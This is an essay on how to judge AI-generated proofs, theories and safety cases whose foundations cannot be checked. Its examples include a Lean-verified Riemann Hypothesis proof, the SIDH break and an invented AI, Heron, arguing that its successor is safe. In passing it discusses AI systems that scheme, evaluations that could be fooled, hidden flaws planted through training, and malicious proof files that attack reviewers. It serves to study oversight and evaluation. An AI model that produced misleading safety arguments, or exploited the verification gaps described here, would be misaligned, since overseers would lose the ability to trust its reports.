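# Judging AI-generated theories, proofs and safety arguments whose foundations cannot yet be checked

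## What it means to judge an argument whose foundations cannot be checked

AI systems now write mathematical proofs, propose scientific theories and argue that other AI systems are safe enough to use. People who receive this work have to decide how far to believe it and what to do based on it. A patient listening to a surgeon, or a judge listening to a forensic expert, also has to weigh a claim without being able to redo the work behind it. Philosophers have long studied such cases as questions of evidence and testimony. AI greatly increases the number of these claims, and people know much less about how AI systems tend to err than about how other people do.

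An argument is hard to judge when every visible step looks sound but the foundations cannot be checked. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and released it as roughly 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. He told Hindustan Times (*Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*) that the printed proof would be far too long for any person to check. A day later the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified both the statement and the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge says he published before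 he had mastered the mathematics around it. Anyone who relies on this proof therefore relies on checking programs, the formal definitions those programs took as given, and other people's reading of those definitions. Theories and safety arguments usually have less support than this.

### Conclusion, inferences, foundations

An argument's conclusion is the claim it makes, and its inferences are the steps that lead to that claim. Its foundations are anything the conclusion depends on that the argument does not establish, such as a premise, a definition, a background theory, a specification or a checking tool. Some foundations matter little, but others are load-bearing assumptions, meaning that if they were false, the argument would no longer support its conclusion. Separating these parts is useful because a reviewer can confirm that every inference is valid and still know nothing about the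 foundations.

In a proof, the weak foundation is often a definition. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026), a polemic against mass-produced machine proofs, takes its example from Leonhard Euler. Around 1750 he claimed that for any solid with flat faces, the number of vertices minus edges plus faces equals 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a square picture frame with mitred corners gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0, and a cube with a cubical hollow inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. The formula holds for convex solids, the kind Euler had in mind, but his claim depended on that restriction and he left it unstated. This description is more exact than DeMillo and Lipton's, which calls the formula incorrect.

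The theory of the aether rested on a valid argument with a false premise. Nineteenth-century physicists knew that light behaves as a wave, and they wrongly assumed that every wave needs a medium to travel in. Together, those premises imply that some medium fills the space that light crosses.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives a hypothetical safety example in which an AI agent writes ten papers about its own successor. Each paper gives evidence that the successor is not scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Ten independent pieces of evidence would make a strong case. But if all ten papers assume the same account of what drives the successor's behaviour, an error in that account would undermine them all. The risk is then much higher than it would be if the evidence were independent,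 even if no paper contains a mistake of its own.

In each of these cases, checking the inferences shows that if assumption A holds, then C does too. Whether anyone should believe C therefore depends on A.

### Why a foundation may be beyond checking

"Cannot be checked" covers at least five situations, and more time or money ends only some of them.

A foundation may be uncheckable because the data or instruments do not exist yet. Physicists gave up the aether only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. Forecasts also fall into this group, because the outcome becomes known only after the decision that depends on it. The missing evidence will come with time, and funding can sometimes bring it sooner, so the practical question is whether the decision can wait.

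Checking may also take more labour than anyone has. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions of Alpöge's argument ran to more than 250,000 pages. One person reading twenty pages a day would need fifty working years to get through that many. Six weeks earlier, the AI company OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts that claimed full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Its models spent an average of three hours on each result, according to the mathematician Benjamin Friedman in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), a post on the site Proofs and Prompts. DeMillo and Lipton report that only 162 of the manuscripts came with a Lean check, which leaves 560 for people to check.

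More money helps with checking if a machine can do the work, as one did with the inferences of the Riemann proof. Otherwise, the number of living specialists limits how much money can help. DeMillo and Lipton argue that a proof nobody can read does not function as a proof at all. That seems right for mathematicians, who want ideas they can reuse, but it is less convincing for someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true.

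A third obstacle is that the concepts may be unfamiliar to people. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a long-open problem in geometry, had made his own work easier, but that he did not know whether anyone understood the proof even now; Argumenty i Fakty's *Математики оказались в сложном положении из-за ИИ* relays the remark from the Financial Times. Hiring more reviewers does little to help. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), doubts that even a giant team of ordinary online gig workers could judge a new piece of string theory, however the task was divided among them. Time can help, because people do learn new concepts, but they may need a lot of it. DeMillo and Lipton estimate that a rigorous definition of Euler's solids took about a century. Bowkis and colleagues also raise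 the possibility that future AI systems will argue from concepts, or from patterns learned from vast amounts of data, that people cannot follow however hard they try.

Sometimes a decisive test exists but would be dangerous to run. The direct way to learn whether a powerful AI system would cause serious harm is to put it in a position to do so and watch. Nobody can responsibly do that, so researchers study substitutes, such as honesty tests, probes of the system's internal workings, and experiments on weaker models. More funding can produce more and better substitutes, but someone still has to judge how much their results reveal about the real system. Time is also less help than it was in physics, where researchers could believe in the aether for decades and revise their view when an experiment contradicted it. Bowkis and colleagues point out that an overly optimistic safety assessment may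 lead a developer to deploy the system before anyone finds the error.

The only available checker may be the same AI that produced the argument, or one much like it. Systems that share training data and methods tend to share blind spots, so a second opinion from a similar system is weaker evidence than it appears, and collecting a thousand more does not fix that. A different kind of checker does help. Hindustan Times makes this case for Lean, whose proof checker applies rules literally, whereas Claude is a statistical system. It adds that programmers have rewritten the checker's core in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in the others. But DeMillo and Lipton report that invalid AI-generated proofs did get past Lean, and that an independently written checker missed the same errors. There is no equivalent of Lean for a safety argument full of judgement calls.

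Secrecy can look like one of these obstacles, but it is much simpler because the owner can quickly remove it by releasing the work. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics underlying particle physics, has a rigorous mathematical foundation. Hindustan Times reports in *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* that the company then kept the 1,147 pages private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with them.

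### Examining the work and examining its source

When people cannot check an argument's foundations, they rely on what they know about where the argument came from. Carlsmith calls this process-focused evaluation, which examines the process that produced an output to learn whether the output has some property, and distinguishes it from output-focused evaluation, which examines the output itself. To judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate, for example, a reader can work through its claims, or can look into the peer review and the reputations of the professors who wrote it.

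Most real judgements rest partly on the argument itself and partly on assumptions about who produced it, often without anyone noticing. In Carlsmith's example, a detective believes Bob's alibi partly because it is long, detailed and consistent, and partly because the detective assumes Bob could not invent so much consistent detail. If Bob were a superintelligence he could, and the same words would be much weaker evidence. Carlsmith makes a similar point about a manager who reviews an employee's code. The review may be good enough to catch honest mistakes but not bugs that the employee hid on purpose, so its value depends on what the manager knows about the employee.

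A reviewer who finds a human colleague's argument persuasive is drawing on long experience of how people go wrong and how hard it is for them to fake good work. Much of that experience does not carry over to AI, so when an AI-generated argument seems right after a careful reading, that is weaker evidence than it would be for a colleague's paper read just as carefully.

Machine checking does not remove the need for trust either. Friedman writes that he believes mathematical claims with a Lean verification, and that doing so is "basically an appeal to authority". He holds that, from the standpoint of strict scepticism, he does not know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them himself. By that standard, almost nobody knows that most of the science they use is true. Lean does check the output, but a person who accepts its result is trusting a process, so the sensible question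 is how good that process is.

### Three ways of evaluating research

How much people must rely on the process depends on what other tools they have. Carlsmith sorts alignment research (the work of making AI systems behave as people intend) by how people can evaluate it. The same sorting applies beyond alignment.

Some research aims to improve a score, an approach called "number-go-up". The standard example is language modelling, where progress means a lower error in predicting internet text. Some alignment research also has this form. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers AI agents that worked on ten known failures, all measurable with public benchmarks or automated auditing tools. Its limitations section states that the benchmarks are only proxies for misbehaviour in real use, that the methods may damage abilities nobody measured, and that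 success may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

Carlsmith uses "normal science" for fields that rely on experiment or formal methods, such as biology, physics and mathematics. Mathematics is included because mathematicians have a good record of agreeing on whether a proof is correct. Reviewers have no single number to go by, so they have to ask whether an experiment was well designed and how to interpret it, and experts can disagree for years. But new data keep arriving and eventually show that bad ideas are wrong.

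In conceptual research, neither tool helps much when someone has to judge the work, so they have to rely on thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith's examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, and he considers the human record in these areas fairly weak, since disagreements persist for generations. He also thinks a safety case, a safety argument set out as structured claims and evidence, is at least partly conceptual. Its evidence may come from experiments, but somebody has to combine the results into an estimate of risk, and no further experiment checks whether they combined them correctly.

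"Conceptual" here describes how work can be evaluated, not how much hard thinking went into it. Carlsmith does not count relativity as conceptual research, even though it was a giant conceptual advance, because physicists could test it using both predictions and mathematics. An AI-generated theory can therefore be extremely strange and still be checkable, while a safety argument that a general reader can easily follow may be nearly impossible to check. Work can also change category. Researchers once discussed deceptive AI systems purely in theory, but some of those hypotheses became testable as the systems improved.

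A commenter on the essay objected that ordinary science depends on conceptual work far more than the essay suggests. The commenter's example was the time nerve cells take to reabsorb a neurotransmitter after releasing it, which some sources put at about 1 millisecond and others at about 10. According to the commenter, the shorter figure comes from measuring how quickly the chemical leaves the gap between two cells and assuming that it leaves by reabsorption, when it mostly diffuses away. Repeating the experiment would give 1 millisecond every time, so the mistake can be found only by questioning whether the experiment measures reabsorption.

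Carlsmith answered that the case belongs to normal science because experimenters can test the thought once somebody has stated it. He is right in his terms, but the example should still worry a reviewer, because experiments correct a bad foundation only after somebody has noticed that it is there. Another commenter thought the three categories distracted from a single scale running from easy to hard to verify. Carlsmith agreed that the scale is what ultimately matters, but kept the categories because they explain why a piece of work falls where it does on the scale.

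### Is checking easier than producing?

Much of the optimism about using AI-generated research rests on the idea that people can recognise good work they could not have produced. Jan Leike, then working on alignment at OpenAI, argued for this idea in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which means that some problems have solutions that are quick to verify but slow to find. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could not play in, buyers can compare phones they could not build, and employers can assess staff in a fraction of the time the job takes.

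His most interesting evidence concerns NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. A paper there takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and 12 hours to review (four reviews of three hours each). Yet separate committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77 per cent of the time. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree on 62.5 per cent of them (both accept one in sixteen, both reject nine in sixteen). So the reviewers were picking up something real, though less than 77 per cent suggests at first sight. Their agreement also doesn't show that their verdicts were correct.

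Leike himself lists exceptions to the claim that evaluating work is easier than producing it. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Work by an adversary may be much harder to evaluate than honest work. For example, someone who controls only the randomness used in training can plant a hidden flaw in a model, and a reviewer who does not know this is possible will not look for it. And if code might be malicious and has to be reviewed before anyone runs it, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the malicious part.

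He makes a further argument, which he repeats in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), a recorded talk. If alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, a person who solved the problem could never convince anyone else, and human research would be in trouble too. An obvious reply is that people who judge human proposals also assume that the author was trying to get it right. Suppose, for illustration, that 2^200 possible proposals look promising to a reviewer and 2^100 of those are correct. A system that isn't trying to be right, and picks at random among the promising ones, finds a correct one with probability 2^−100. Selecting harder for promising appearance does not improve the odds. The same count applies to human authors, who are sometimes right, so it doesn't show that the task is hopeless. But it does mean that something other than appearance has to steer the author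 towards the truth, and process-focused evaluation examines whether anything does.

I think the crux is an asymmetry that comes up in the exchange under Carlsmith's essay. If an AI system is asked whether a paper is missing a key idea and names one, the reader can usually confirm that the idea is missing, but if it replies that the paper looks fine, the reader has nothing to confirm. Leike's talk makes the same point about code. A programmer who is shown the faulty line and an input that triggers the fault can verify the bug far more easily than find it, but the assistant that found this bug might not have found all of them. Complexity theory has a parallel. Claiming that there is a flaw is like claiming that an NP problem has a solution, which can be proved briefly by giving the solution. Claiming that there is no flaw is like claiming that no solution exists, and most researchers doubt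 that there is always a short proof of that.

Carlsmith replied that getting good suggestions from an AI system is a general problem, no worse for alignment than for, say, designing a better model architecture, provided the system is not deliberately holding back. That may be true of producing research, but someone deciding whether to rely on a finished argument needs to know what it leaves out. A machine can check every inference in a formal proof because the steps form a finite list, but reviewers have no comparable list of foundations. Euler's readers could have checked each line of his reasoning without learning that it assumed convexity, because he never stated that assumption.

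## Listing what the conclusion depends on

A reviewer can compile the missing list of foundations and use it in five steps. The reviewer first states the conclusion exactly, then writes down every foundation, including definitions, tools and unstated premises. The third step is to suppose each foundation false in turn and see how much of the conclusion still follows, which identifies the load-bearing assumptions. The reviewer then notes who could check each foundation, how, and by when. The last step is to restate the result as a conditional conclusion, "if A holds, then C", where A contains everything still unchecked.

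Mathematicians began making such lists for Alpöge's proof within days. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, presents a 265-page guide that he wrote with the help of three AI systems. It derives the Riemann Hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses in classical language, none of which it proves outright. It also lists the published results that the Lean code uses. A person who relies on the guide alone therefore has a conclusion that is conditional on thirteen hypotheses. A person who relies on the Lean code has a much shorter list, because Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Lean has a command that prints the axioms behind any theorem, but no such command exists for a theory written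 in English.

### An invented example

In this invented case, a developer asks its current AI system, Heron, to work out how training shapes a model's goals. Heron experiments on forty small models and proposes the theory that a model's goals settle during the first tenth of its training, and that later training makes the model better at pursuing them without changing them. According to Heron, this happens because early learning lays down internal structure that all later learning builds on. Heron then applies the theory to Osprey, the developer's next model, which is ten thousand times larger than any of the forty. The developer tested Osprey for harmful goals halfway through its training and found none. Heron concludes that Osprey is safe.

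The claim that Osprey is "safe" is too vague to check. The developer plans to use Osprey for six months as a programming agent on its own systems. It defines serious harm as theft of the model, sabotage of research or lasting damage to those systems. So the exact conclusion is that Osprey will cause no serious harm during six months of internal use. Releasing Osprey to the public would need a different argument.

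Spelling out the conclusion also helps to find unstated premises. The conclusion is about harm, but the theory and the tests are only about goals. Heron never stated the premise that connects them, which is that a model without harmful goals does no serious harm. Another way to find missing premises is to look for a case where every stated premise is true but the conclusion is false, as the picture frame was for Euler. Here, Osprey could have good goals and still wipe a database by mistake.

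The developer ends up with six foundations.

| Foundation | What happens if it is false | Who could check it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Goals settle in the first tenth of training and then stay fixed | The argument survives if they settle by a third of the way through, and fails if they never settle | Outside researchers, on small models, in a few months |
| Osprey follows the same pattern as the small models | The argument fails | The developer, by training another model of Osprey's size |
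| The tests would have found a harmful goal | The argument fails | A separate team, by planting harmful goals in copies of Osprey, in a few weeks |
| The developer ran the tests halfway through training | The argument fails if the tests came before goals had settled | An engineer with the training logs, in an afternoon |
| Early structure is the reason goals settle | The small-model results stand, but Heron loses its main reason for extending them to Osprey | Specialists in the internal workings of models, perhaps in years |
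| A model without harmful goals does no serious harm | Only a claim about deliberate harm survives | Anyone who can think of an accident |

When we suppose that a premise is false, we also have to decide how far wrong it is. Heron's figure of one tenth could be off by a factor of three without affecting the argument, because the tests came so late. But the argument does depend on the claim that goals settle at all. It also depends, less obviously, on Heron's explanation. The explanation could be wrong even if every measurement on the forty models was right. But those measurements are weak evidence about a model ten thousand times larger unless there is some reason for the pattern to continue, and the explanation is the reason Heron gives.

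Testing foundations one at a time can also miss weaknesses they share. Suppose the developer had run two sets of tests, either of which would be enough to support the conclusion. The conclusion would then survive if only one set were wrong. But if both sets checked for the same known warning signs, both could miss the same unknown kind of harmful goal, so the reviewer should also ask whether the conclusion would hold if both were wrong.

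Going by the table, the engineer should open the logs today. The premise about accidents is false as written, and the quickest fix is to narrow the conclusion to deliberate harm. Planting harmful goals in copies of Osprey is probably worth a few weeks' delay, although planted goals may be easier to find than goals that arise on their own. Nobody will settle the explanation in time, and directly checking whether Osprey follows the same pattern as the small models would cost about as much as Osprey did.

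If the logs confirm the date of the tests, the conclusion is: *if Osprey's goals had stopped changing by halfway through its training, and if the tests would have found a harmful goal, then Osprey will do no serious harm on purpose during six months of internal use.* This is a much weaker claim than "Osprey is safe". Someone still has to assign probabilities to the two conditions, but a manager who has never read Heron's theory can now see what the decision depends on.

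### Doubtful and unexamined premises

A premise is doubtful if somebody has examined it and found a reason to hesitate, and unexamined if nobody has looked. If goals settled noticeably later in the largest of Heron's forty models than in the smallest, for example, the extension to Osprey would be doubtful, and rereading the same forty results would not remove the doubt. Calling a premise unexamined is not evidence against it, because checking may confirm it or refute it. The premise about accidents and the date of the tests were both unexamined. The first failed within a minute of being checked, but the logs may confirm the second.

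Reviewers should usually check the unexamined premises before the doubtful ones. Many can be checked quickly, and a reviewer who hasn't looked has little idea how much any of them will matter. A doubtful premise may take a year of research to settle, and sometimes it is better to leave it unresolved and look for an argument that doesn't need it. Reviewers can easily spend all their time on doubtful premises, because those are the ones people argue about. An author's list of limitations is also likely to consist of doubtful premises, because the author had to notice a premise before doubting it.

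### Asking for a second derivation

The developer could ask Heron for another argument that doesn't depend on how goals form. Suppose Osprey has no internet access and cannot alter its own files, and staff approve every change it makes before the change takes effect. Then even a model with harmful goals might be unable to do serious harm. This argument depends on the restrictions working and on staff recognising sabotage when they see it. But if both arguments are sound apart from their assumptions, the conclusion loses its support only when both sets of assumptions fail, so the developer would still have a case if only the theory of goals were completely wrong. Unlike the first argument, the second also covers some accidents.

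The second argument helps less if its list overlaps with the first argument's. Suppose the staff find sabotage by using a program that looks for signs of harmful intent, and the same program ran the tests halfway through training. Then both arguments need that program to work, and the conclusion depends on it as much as before. The reviewer can check for this by comparing the lists. Asking for "an independent argument" is not enough, since Heron may reword the first one and inadvertently keep the same premise.

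Number theory has an extreme case of this method working. Gauss made a conjecture about class numbers, which measure how far certain number systems depart from unique factorisation into primes. In 1918 Erich Hecke showed that the conjecture follows from a generalised form of the Riemann Hypothesis for a particular family of functions. In 1934 Hans Heilbronn showed that it also follows if that generalised hypothesis is false for some function in the family. Together the two results proved Gauss's conjecture, even though nobody knew whether the generalised hypothesis was true. Arguments about AI systems will rarely split into two cases this neatly, but a reviewer can always ask whether the conclusion would still hold if the main theory were false, and why.

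### Theorems that assume the Riemann Hypothesis

Mathematicians have openly relied on the Riemann Hypothesis for more than a century without a proof. Montgomery and Vaughan's number theory textbook has a chapter called *Conditional estimates*, whose first theorem begins "Assume RH". Many theorems that assume the hypothesis are very precise. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld proved that, if the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to any x of at least 2,657 differs from a standard estimate by less than √x · ln x / (8π). For primes up to a trillion, that allows an error of about 1.1 million in a count of about 37.6 billion. Readers could check Schoenfeld's proof in 1976 even though nobody could prove the hypothesis it assumed.

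The label is useful when the assumption's status changes. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results conditional on the hypothesis, and that the November proof confirms them. Nobody had to reread old papers to find unstated uses of the hypothesis.

It matters exactly which hypothesis each theorem names. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the classical hypothesis. Alpöge's code also proves a generalised version for a wider family called Dirichlet L-functions, and Rubinstein and Sutherland checked those theorems too. But Christopher Hooley's 1967 theorem on Artin's conjecture, another old problem about primes, assumes an extended version for other number systems. Alpöge expects his method to reach that version, but the November proof does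 not include it, so Hooley's theorem remains conditional. If a paper had said only "under standard conjectures", its readers would have had to work this out themselves.

Mathematicians also try to prove conditional results again without the assumption. In 1923 Hardy and Littlewood used the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which is still unproved, to show that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes. Ivan Vinogradov proved the same result without it in 1937. In 1976 Gary Miller found a test for whether a number is prime, whose speed was guaranteed only if the generalised Riemann hypothesis was true. A test found in 2002 is guaranteed to be fast without that assumption.

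When an assumption turns out to be false, the results that depended on it lose their support, but they may still be true. The Mertens conjecture, which Thomas Stieltjes stated in 1885, put a limit on a running total connected with the primes, and it would have implied the Riemann Hypothesis. A great deal of computation supported the conjecture, but Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved it in 1985. Their disproof ruled out one way of proving the Riemann Hypothesis but gave no reason to think the hypothesis false. The same applies to the load-bearing test. If Heron's theory is wrong, the developer has lost an argument that Osprey is harmless but has not learned that Osprey is dangerous.

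### How cryptographers lost SIDH

Cryptographers have to rely on unproved assumptions in systems that people use. Most encryption depends on a hardness assumption, the claim that nobody can solve a certain mathematical problem in a practical amount of time. Cryptographers usually have no proof of this, so they write the problem down exactly, publish it and spend years trying to solve it.

SIDH, proposed in 2011, was a method for two people to agree on a secret key over a public channel, even if an eavesdropper had a quantum computer. Each person starts from the same elliptic curve, a curve whose points can be added together, and applies a secret map called an isogeny to reach a second curve. They publish the second curves and keep the maps private. *Improved torsion-point attacks on SIDH variants* (de Quehen, Kutas and colleagues, 2020) briefly describes SIDH's security as depending on the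 presumed difficulty of finding an isogeny between two such curves.

SIDH also requires each person to publish where their secret map sends certain agreed points, so that both arrive at the same key. In his slides, 小貫 (2022), *SIDHへの鍵復元攻撃について*, Hiroshi Onuki of the University of Tokyo distinguishes two problems. The first is to find the map from the two curves, and the second is to find it from the two curves and the images of the extra points. SIDH needed the second problem to be hard, which is a stronger assumption because the attacker has more information. A reviewer who listed "isogenies are hard to find" would have recorded the first assumption instead of the one SIDH depended on.

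The extra points had worried people for years. Christophe Petit had already used them to break versions of SIDH with unusual settings. De Quehen and colleagues went further and broke a group version with six or more participants. But they stressed that their results revealed no weakness in SIKE, the version entered in a competition run by NIST, the American standards agency. Microsoft offered 50,000 dollars for breaking a reduced version of SIKE. By the distinction above, the assumption was doubtful in some settings, but in SIKE's own settings people had examined it and found nothing wrong.

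SIKE advanced to the fourth round of the competition on 5 July 2022, according to the slides for Castryck and Decru's 2023 talk. The best general attack known at the time needed roughly the fourth root of p steps, where p is a large prime that sets the size of the problem. At SIKE's lowest security level, p has 434 binary digits, so the attack would take about 2^108 steps, or about 10^16 years on a computer doing a billion steps a second.

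On 30 July the Cryptology ePrint Archive received a paper by two researchers at KU Leuven. The first version of their program recovered a key at that level in about 62 minutes on a single processor core. *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2022), the final version of the paper, gives a time of about ten minutes. 小貫 lists the first version's time for the highest level as 20 hours and 37 minutes. Doge Protocol, a user of NIST's public forum, posted the news there, also on 30 July, in *Key recovery attack on SIDH* (2022). Two days later Andrew Sutherland, who would help to check the Riemann proof in 2026, prepared a demonstration for *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (Sutherland, 2022), in which the program solved Microsoft's 50,000-dollar challenge in under five minutes.

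SIKE left the competition, but as *MCSI* (2026) recounts, the attack did not affect CSIDH, a related method that does not involve publishing the extra points. The attack also did not solve the general problem of finding an isogeny between two given curves. Cryptographers could tell within days what the attack had broken because they had written down what each scheme assumed. Repairing SIDH has been harder. *POKEx* (2026) identifies three things the attack needed: the published points, the known degree of the secret map (a measure of its size), and the fact that this degree is a product of small prime powers. Designers have tried removing one or another of these, but according to *POKEx*, none of the repaired versions has proved truly practical.

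### What a new AI-made theory lacks

"Goals settle early in training" lacks the fixed meaning that the Riemann Hypothesis has for mathematicians and the SIDH problem had for cryptographers. One laboratory might define a goal as whatever a model pursues in tests, and another as some pattern in its internal workings. The two could then reach opposite verdicts without disagreeing about any measurement.

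SIDH also had many independent attackers who stood to gain money or reputation by breaking it. Heron's theory has hardly any. The developer owns the data and would like to use Osprey. Many copies of Heron could attack the theory over a weekend, but they would probably share Heron's blind spots. Mathematicians have had 167 years to find a counterexample to the Riemann Hypothesis, and cryptographers had eleven to break SIDH, but the developer may want to start using Osprey within weeks.

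Long exposure is evidence because capable people tried to find a fault and would probably have announced one, but it is not proof either, as SIDH and the Mertens conjecture both show. Eleven years in which nobody looked would be very weak evidence. With SIDH, it was also obvious when someone had succeeded, because the program produced the secret key and anyone could run it. A supposed counterexample to Heron's theory might instead start an argument about whether the model's goals had really changed.

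The developer could partly close this gap by publishing an exact definition of a goal, a way to measure one and a training recipe for small models, then offering a prize for any model whose measured goals change after the first tenth of training. Outsiders could then try to disprove the assumption in the first row of the table. The assumption in the second row, that Osprey behaves like the small models, is much harder to test, because few people outside the developer could afford to train a model of Osprey's size. Almost nobody will probably have tried to disprove it by the time the decision is made.

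## What a machine-checked proof establishes

A Lean proof comes closer than any other AI product to listing all its foundations. When Lean accepts a proof, a program has confirmed that one exact formal statement follows from a short list of axioms. Both the statement and the program can still be wrong. In 2026, an AI system proved a statement that did not mean what was intended, and people using AI found several ways to make checking programs accept false proofs.

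### From a claim to an accepted proof

Lean and Rocq are programs called proof assistants. People who use them start from an informal claim, such as the Riemann hypothesis. This hypothesis is about the zeta function, which takes a complex number and returns another. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Riemann conjectured that every other zero has real part 1/2.

Somebody then has to turn the claim into a formal statement. Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines: for every complex number s, if zeta of s is 0, s is not a negative even integer and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. Lean confirms that the statement is well formed, but only a reader can confirm that it expresses what Riemann meant. Even the exclusion of 1, which looks odd, needs explaining. Ordinary mathematics gives the zeta function no value at 1, but Lean requires a function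 to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib supplies one and the statement has to exclude it.

The statement also depends on definitions. Mathlib defines "zeta" using other definitions, and a mistake in any of them would change what the theorem means, even though its wording would stay the same. Mathlib's definitions have many users, who would probably notice if familiar theorems stopped being provable. A new definition that an AI system wrote for a single proof hasn't been tested by such use, so it deserves most of a reviewer's reading time.

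Authors usually write a Lean proof as a series of commands, which Lean expands into a complete formal object called a proof term. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type. A proof of "A and B" is a pair that contains a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Checking a proof therefore means checking that an object has the right type, much as a programming language can check that a program doesn't add a number to a name.

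A small part of Lean called the kernel does this checking. It examines the finished proof term, so it doesn't matter whether a professor, Claude or faulty software produced the term. Once the kernel accepts it, readers no longer have to trust the author's reasoning, but they still have to trust the kernel and whatever the proof took as given.

The list of axioms shows what the proof assumes. Lean's three standard axioms are, roughly, that two statements are equal if each implies the other, that an element can be chosen from any non-empty collection, and that equivalent objects can be merged into one. Most mathematicians accept all three. An author can add more, and the theorem is then conditional on them. An author can also write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. Lean treats the gap as an extra axiom, so it appears on the list even when the theorem looks finished on screen and the gap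 is in an earlier result it uses.

### Checking a proof from a stranger

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which may exploit bugs or mislead the reader. It groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones. A Lean file can run its own code while Lean processes it, and that code could change how Lean reads the theorem or interfere with the reviewer's computer.

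The manual describes a series of increasingly strict checks. The last row of this table adds a second kernel, which Comparator, the strictest tool, now supports.

| Check | What it rules out | What remains on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Lean marks the theorem as proved | Gaps and honest mistakes in this proof | The earlier results it uses |
| The reviewer prints the list of axioms | Gaps and added axioms anywhere behind the theorem | That no code interfered with Lean |
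| A separate tool runs the stored proof through the kernel again | Simple tricks that add unchecked theorems | That nobody forged the stored files |
| Comparator | A changed statement, or code that attacks the reviewer's computer | Comparator, its sandbox and the kernel |
| Comparator with a second kernel | An error in only one kernel | That no proof exploits errors in both |

Every row also takes for granted that Lean's logic is consistent and that the statement means what people think it means.

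Lean's *Comparator* checks an author's proof against a theorem statement supplied by the reviewer. The reviewer writes the theorem in a trusted file and leaves the proof blank. Comparator builds the author's version in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and exports it as plain data. It then confirms that both files use the same statement and definitions, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. The reviewer must not have opened the author's files in Lean beforehand, because opening them could have altered the trusted file.

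The Riemann proof went through checks of this kind within days. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that dozens of people recompiled it without finding an error. Two comparison tools confirmed that its statement matched the one already in Mathlib. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports that Sutherland also checked the proof with independently written kernels. The nanoda kernel accepted it in about 28 minutes, and con-leche in a little over three. A third kernel, lean4lean, accepted all 175,187 files, although Sutherland first had to raise a limit on computing steps for five of them.

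### When the formal statement is wrong

A misformalisation is a formal statement that does not express the informal claim. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization*, described a case on 10 January. A project on the distribution of primes needed an inequality. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, translated the written version into Lean, and AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's AI prover, quickly proved the Lean statement.

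But Lean had treated the division in the exponent as whole-number division, which discards the remainder, so 3/2 became 1 and n^(3/2) became n^1. For n = 100, the intended value is 1,000 and the formal one is 100. AlphaProof had produced a valid proof of the wrong inequality. Tao thought the mistake was probably his, because the statement had "looked" right and he had not reviewed it carefully enough. He added that a person formalising it might have noticed that the result was suspiciously easy to prove, whereas an AI tool might not.

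Tao expected the error to come out eventually, because the wrong inequality would not have worked where the project needed it later. This kind of check gives reassurance about the intermediate steps of a large proof, so nobody has to read them one by one. It does not cover the final theorem, because no later step depends on that theorem.

The Riemann proof was well protected here because its statement was in Mathlib before the proof existed, so Alpöge did not have to write one. HeadTopics reports that Sutherland also checked whether the proof could be used to prove other statements equivalent to the hypothesis. A reviewer can similarly test an unfamiliar definition by deriving a well-known result from it. Trying simple numbers also helps. Putting n = 100 into both versions of Tao's inequality would have revealed the mistake.

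Leaving part of a statement for the solver to fill in is especially risky. *Comparator* gives the example of a challenge to decide whether the Riemann Hypothesis is true or false, with the answer left blank. A solver could fill the blank with "the Riemann Hypothesis" and prove only that the hypothesis is true if and only if it is true. Comparator would accept this, so Lean requires a further check, by a person if necessary, whenever the solver supplies a definition. Even when nothing is left blank, people can disagree about what a statement should say. According to Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations passed checkers built by community members, while mathematicians still debated whether it answered the original question.

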